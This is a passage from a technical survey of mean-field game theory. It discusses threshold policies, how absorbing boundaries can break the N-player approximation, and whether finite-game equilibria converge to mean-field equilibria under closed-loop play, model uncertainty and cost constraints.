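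The best policy has two thresholds. When an opportunity arrives, an agent below the lower threshold moves up to it, and one above the upper threshold moves down to it. Between opportunities, the agent's state can drift outside the range between the thresholds. If there are two opportunities a year on average, 13.5% of years have none. Ferrari and colleagues calculate the long-run share of time an agent spends at each level, including levels outside the range.

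Agents interact through a single number, such as a market price that depends on everyone's productivity. Both thresholds fall as this number rises, which helps prove that exactly one stationary equilibrium exists. The stated contributions do not include a result for N agents.

The mean-field policy would pass the admissibility test, because an agent's permitted times and the way its state moves between them do not depend on other agents. A proof would still have to control the effect of random prices on long-run profits. Each agent would also need its own clock, because random dates shared by all agents would be common noise.

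### How a boundary can defeat the approximation

A boundary can complicate a game even if agents are allowed to cross it. *N-player games and mean field games with absorption* (Campi and Fischer, 2016) describes games in which agents leave for good when they exit a given region, as a firm does when it goes bankrupt. The remaining agents respond only to one another.

Campi and Fischer prove that with enough noise, the mean-field policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium for any given ε > 0 once N is large enough, even against deviators who observe everyone's past states. They assume that the noise acts in every direction, that costs and population effects are bounded and suitably continuous, and that the policy is continuous in the agent's past path for almost every path of the noise. The theorem does not give a rate at which ε shrinks as N grows.

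Noise matters because an agent's exit time can change abruptly. If a path just touches the boundary, a tiny push inwards can keep the agent in the game until the end. With noise in every direction, a path that touches the boundary almost always crosses it at once, so a slight change in the population rarely changes the exit time by much.

Campi and Fischer's counterexample has no noise after the start. Each agent starts at position 1 or −1 and carries a mark of +1 or −1, all with equal probability. For two units of time it chooses a velocity between −1 and 1. The population pushes everyone to the left at a speed D, equal to the absolute value of the average mark or 1/4, whichever is smaller. Agents can leave early only by being at position 2 at time 1. An agent pays 1 per unit of time, plus

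1 + (time × position)/12

when it leaves or when the game ends.

With infinitely many agents, the average mark is zero, so D = 0. An agent that starts at 1 can barely reach the exit by moving right at full speed, for a total cost of 2.17. An agent that starts at −1 cannot reach the exit and does best by moving left throughout. Agents following the mean-field policy move this way, and any still in the game after time 1 move left.

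If N is odd, the marks cannot average zero. D is then at least 1/N, and everyone who heads for the exit misses it.

| Start | Mean-field policy, infinite population | Mean-field policy, N odd | Always moving left, N odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.17 | 3.17 | 2.83 |
| −1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Average | 2.33 | 2.83 | 2.67 |

The push to the left also lowers every cost in the last two columns by D/3, which does not affect the comparison. Campi and Fischer conclude that a deviator lowers its cost by at least 1/12. The exact average reduction is 1/6, and for an agent that starts at 1 it is 1/3. For even N the marks can cancel, but this becomes rare as N grows, and with 100 agents it happens about 8% of the time.

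The approximation fails in this example because half the agents follow paths that only just reach the exit, so a population error that shrinks to zero still changes their costs by a fixed amount. A jump in the policy does not cause the failure, since the policy varies smoothly with the agent's starting position. Campi and Fischer point out that if there is no absorption, the link between the two games holds even without noise.

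*N-player games and mean-field games with smooth dependence on past absorptions* (2019) extends the positive result to games in which the agents who remain are also affected by how many have left. It also allows the drift and costs to grow linearly instead of being bounded.

To check a mean-field policy for this problem near a boundary, one can simulate N agents and measure the fraction that narrowly avoid crossing the boundary or cross it only slightly. If that fraction does not shrink as N grows, adding agents may not improve the approximation.

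## Whether equilibria of the finite games converge to mean-field equilibria

The approximation theorem shows that a mean-field equilibrium policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium when all N agents use it. This does not imply that exact equilibria of the finite games converge to a mean-field equilibrium as N grows, because an ε-Nash equilibrium may be far from every exact one.

Suppose each of N people can join a club. A member earns the fraction of people who have joined, and everyone else earns nothing. In the mean-field game, nobody joining is an equilibrium, since someone who joins alone earns zero, and everyone joining is another. With 100 people, someone who joins alone earns 0.01, so nobody joining is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.01. But joining always earns at least 0.01, so in the only exact equilibrium everyone joins and earns 1. The same reasoning applies for every N with ε = 1/N, so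 when N is large, nobody joining is a good approximate equilibrium that is far from the only exact one.

This may not matter if someone can tell the agents which policy to follow, since few people would deviate to gain 0.01 points, but it matters more for predicting what the agents will do.

### Mean-field equilibria that finite games do not approach

Nutz, San Martin and Tan (2018) study a bank run in *Convergence to the Mean Field Game Limit*. Each depositor has a private signal of how likely the bank is to fail, and this signal rises over time. A depositor withdraws once the signal, plus a constant times the fraction of depositors who have already withdrawn, reaches the interest rate. In the mean-field game, a fraction is an equilibrium at a given time if, when that fraction of depositors has withdrawn, exactly the same fraction wants to withdraw. There may be several equilibria at a given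 time.

Whether finite games approach such an equilibrium depends on how strongly depositors react to one another. If withdrawals by an extra 1% of people would make less than another 1% want to withdraw, the equilibrium is a limit of finite ones. If they would make much more than 1% want to withdraw, it is not, because the signals of finitely many depositors are random, and sometimes no number of withdrawals near the equilibrium fraction is consistent with them. Any equilibrium of the finite game must then lie elsewhere, so the fraction can at most be one of several possible values of a random limit. In borderline cases, the equilibrium may or may not be a limit of finite ones.

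*On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues, 2018) gives a two-state example in which the mean-field game has exactly three equilibria and the finite games approach only one of them.

*Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* (Cecchin and Dianetti, 2026) explains this kind of selection for a class of games in which agents steer their own state towards a target that depends on the population's average. Averaging the equilibrium equations over all agents leaves equations for the average alone. As N grows, these approach the optimality conditions of a single decision-maker who controls the average. The averages in the finite equilibria therefore approach minimisers of that decision-maker's cost. Mean-field equilibria need only satisfy the first-order conditions for a minimum, so some of them are not limits of finite-game equilibria.

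For almost every starting average, there is only one minimiser. In some symmetric examples there are several, and the limit is then random, with each minimiser equally likely.

### The compactness argument

More general proofs show only that every limit of the finite games' equilibria is an equilibrium of some kind, without identifying which one. The argument is simplest with finitely many states and no cost limits. Suppose that policies depend only on time and an agent's own state, and that for each N, the game with N agents has an equilibrium in which every agent follows the policy πᴺ.

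1. **Extract a limit.** A policy is a finite list of probabilities, so a subsequence of the policies πᴺ converges to some policy π.
2. **Show that it is consistent.** When everyone follows πᴺ, the empirical distribution stays close to the flow Ψ(πᴺ), with an error of order 1/√N. The earlier proof of this never used the fact that the policy was an equilibrium. Since Ψ is continuous, the empirical distributions approach L = Ψ(π).
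3. **Show that it is optimal.** Agent 1 cannot gain by switching to another policy π′, so V⁽¹⁾(π′, πᴺ, …, πᴺ) ≤ V⁽¹⁾(πᴺ, πᴺ, …, πᴺ). The left side approaches V(π′, L) and the right side approaches V(π, L), so V(π′, L) ≤ V(π, L).

The policy π and flow L are therefore a mean-field equilibrium. Another subsequence may converge to a different equilibrium, but if the mean-field equilibrium is unique, the whole sequence converges to it. The argument also works if each πᴺ is only an ε-equilibrium, with ε shrinking to zero. These approximate equilibria can also converge to limits that exact equilibria cannot, such as the empty club.

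### When agents do not react to one another

*On the connection between symmetric N-player games and mean field games* (Fischer, 2014) carries out these steps for agents who move in continuous time under random shocks. A policy in this setting is not a finite list of numbers, so Fischer records every agent's whole path, actions and shocks in one empirical distribution, and uses bounds on their size to show that a subsequence of these distributions converges. Any limit is consistent with probability 1.

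The strategies in this theorem are open-loop, so an agent's actions depend on the random shocks and starting states but not on how the states then develop. If agent 1 deviates, the others' actions stay the same, although their states may change. To prove optimality, Fischer gives agent 1 a nearly optimal response to the limiting flow. This deviation moves the agents' paths by an average squared distance of order 1/N, so the flow keeps the same limit. If agent 1 could do better against the limiting flow, it could therefore do better in a large finite game.

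The proof assumes that the limiting flow is deterministic. Fischer shows that this holds if the agents' starting states, strategies and shocks are independent and identically distributed. Approximate equilibria of this kind exist if the set of actions is compact, the costs and dynamics are bounded, and a deviating agent knows only its own starting state and shocks. For games without random shocks, *On the asymptotic nature of first order mean field games* (2019) gives a simpler proof.

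### When agents do react

Fischer left open the case of closed-loop policies, in which agents respond to one another's states. One agent's deviation can then move the whole population, no matter how large N is.

*The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games* (2015) proved convergence for such policies using a single equation for an agent's value as a function of its own state and the population distribution. This approach needs the equation to have a smooth solution, which exists only if the mean-field equilibrium is unique.

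*On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game* (Lacker, 2018) removed the need for the mean-field equilibrium to be unique. The proof lets each agent in turn switch to the same alternative policy and averages over the N resulting games. Each switch multiplies the probability of each possible history of the game by some factor. Because the agents' shocks are independent, the average of the N factors approaches 1 as N grows. Some agents may be influential, but too few to affect this average.

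The proof requires noise in every agent's state. As *Closed-loop convergence for mean field games with common noise* explains, this noise also prevents agents from reliably detecting and punishing a deviation. If agents could observe each other's actions, threats of punishment could support many equilibria in the finite games that have no counterpart in the mean-field game.

### Why the limit may be random

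Lacker's theorem shows that every limit of the finite-game equilibria is a weak mean-field equilibrium. In a weak equilibrium, the flow may be random even without an outside shock such as common noise, and an agent's policy may depend on the flow so far. Consistency requires the flow at each time to equal the distribution of an agent's state given the flow up to that time.

Suppose an odd number N of animals start on the left or right of a field, each independently and with equal probability. They all then go to the side where most of them started. If each animal values being with the herd more than it dislikes moving, none gains by going elsewhere. As N grows, the fraction starting on the left approaches one half, but the herd still ends up on each side half the time, so the limit is a random choice between two ordinary mean-field equilibria.

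Some weak equilibria are not choices of this kind. Suppose the animals must choose a position before they know where the herd will gather. It may be best to wait in the middle, but an animal that knew the herd would gather on the left would go there at once. So "wait in the middle, then go left" can be one outcome of a weak equilibrium without being an ordinary equilibrium. Lacker notes that this cannot happen in games where everyone acts only once.

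If the dynamics do not depend on the population and the rewards are suitably concave and monotone, the mean-field game has only one weak equilibrium, and it is deterministic. The equilibria of the finite games then converge to it.

In the other direction, Lacker proves that every ordinary mean-field equilibrium is a limit of approximate finite equilibria. *Closed-loop convergence for mean field games with common noise* extends this to weak equilibria if all agents can also see a common random signal. It left open whether policies that depend only on the current states would be enough.

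### Both directions under model uncertainty

*Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves results in both directions for a game with finitely many states and discounted rewards. Agents know only a set of possible transition probabilities and maximise their reward under the worst of them. The population's future depends on which probabilities apply, so policies respond to the current population distribution as well as to an agent's own state.

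A mean-field equilibrium policy that is continuous in the distribution is an ε-equilibrium of the finite game for large N. Conversely, if the finite games' equilibrium policies converge uniformly to a policy that is continuous in the distribution, the limit is a mean-field equilibrium. The animals' rule of joining the majority is discontinuous when half of them are on each side, which is exactly where an infinite herd starts.

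The second theorem assumes that the policies converge. Liang and colleagues show that a subsequence does converge if a small change in the distribution changes all the policies by a uniformly small amount. They also prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, but leave open whether the mean-field game always has one. Their agents have the same actions available whatever the population does, so the feasible set cannot change between the finite game and its limit.

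### How a cost limit can break convergence

In the two-day epidemic with a risk limit of exactly 0.5, the mean-field game has no equilibrium. The finite games do. If everyone else stays at home, a person who goes out with probability α has a risk of

0.5 + 0.45α/N,

because that person makes up 1/N of the population. If others go out too, the risk is higher. Staying at home is therefore the only feasible policy whatever the others do, and everyone staying at home is the only equilibrium for every N.

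Nobody goes out in the limit either. This flow is consistent, but staying at home is not optimal against it, because going out alone then adds no risk and earns half a point more. The finite equilibria therefore converge to a limit that is not a mean-field equilibrium.

Among N people, someone who broke the limit by going out alone would gain 0.5 − 0.45/N points and exceed the limit by 0.45/N. The gain per unit of excess risk is about 1.11N − 1 points, which is the unbounded penalty found earlier for the mean-field game, 1.11/ℓ − 1, with ℓ = 1/N.

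The compactness argument fails at the third step. Going out for certain is feasible against the limiting flow, so the proof has to compare it with staying at home. But going out with any positive probability is infeasible in every finite game, so we can't learn anything about this deviation from the finite equilibria. This problem did not arise in the approximation theorem because its proof started from deviations that were feasible among N agents.

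### Repairing the argument with strict feasibility

Hu and Lyu prove only the direction from the mean-field game to the finite game. The following argument for the other direction uses their assumptions but is not one of their theorems.

Suppose that, for each N, it is a constrained Nash equilibrium for all agents to follow πᴺ. Let q be a policy whose costs against Ψ(πᴺ) are all at most γ0 − δ. Let e be the error bound from the approximation theorem, and let N be large enough that e ≤ δ.

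Take any policy π′ that meets the thresholds against Ψ(πᴺ). Mix its occupation measure with that of q, giving q a weight of e/δ. The mixture costs at most γ0 − e against the flow, and so at most γ0 among N agents. Agent 1 may therefore switch to it, but cannot gain by doing so. Since the mixture earns at most (T + 1)rₘₐₓe/δ less than π′,

V(π′, Ψ(πᴺ)) ≤ V(πᴺ, Ψ(πᴺ)) + e(2 + (T + 1)rₘₐₓ/δ).

The policy πᴺ also exceeds each threshold by at most e against this flow. So an exact equilibrium of the finite game is an approximate equilibrium of the mean-field game, with the same error bounds as in the approximation theorem.

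These errors vanish as N grows. Mixing in slightly more of a strictly feasible policy also compensates for the difference between Ψ(πᴺ) and its limit. The limit of any convergent subsequence is therefore an exact constrained mean-field equilibrium.

The argument needs slack only against the limiting flow and flows close to it. In the epidemic with a limit of 0.5, there is no slack when nobody goes out, because every policy then has a risk of exactly 0.5. Raising the limit to 0.501 restores convergence. Everyone staying at home is then no longer an equilibrium, and with 450 people or more, one person could go out alone with probability 1 without breaking the limit.

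These are the probabilities of going out when everyone uses the same equilibrium policy:

| People N | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.501 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.444 | 0.019 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.469 | 0.043 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.471 | 0.047 | 0 |
| Mean-field game | 0.471 | 0.047 | no equilibrium |

When the constraint has less slack, the finite game needs more people for its equilibrium to be close to the mean-field equilibrium in relative terms. With 10 people, the equilibrium probability is 6% below the mean-field value when the limit is 0.6 and 60% below it when the limit is 0.501.

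Like the approximation theorem, the convergence result requires no slack if other agents cannot affect whether a policy is feasible. Shared constraints require a separate theorem, which covers only variational equilibria.

### Random limits under a cost limit

If everyone learns the result before acting, a coin toss between two mean-field equilibria gives a weak equilibrium when there are no cost limits, but it may not when expected cost is limited.

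In the robbery example, suppose a coin toss sets everyone's probability of going out to either 0.113 or 0.887. Someone who follows the crowd has a risk of 0.1 either way and earns 0.5 points on average. But if the limit on risk applies to the average over both outcomes, this person can raise their average reward to 0.549 by going out for certain when the streets are busy and with probability 0.098 when they are quiet. Their average risk is still 0.1.

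The deviation gains points because the two equilibria have different multipliers. A unit of risk yields 8.87 points when the streets are busy and only 1.127 when they are quiet. A coin toss between two constrained equilibria can be a weak equilibrium under such a limit only if the same multiplier works for both.
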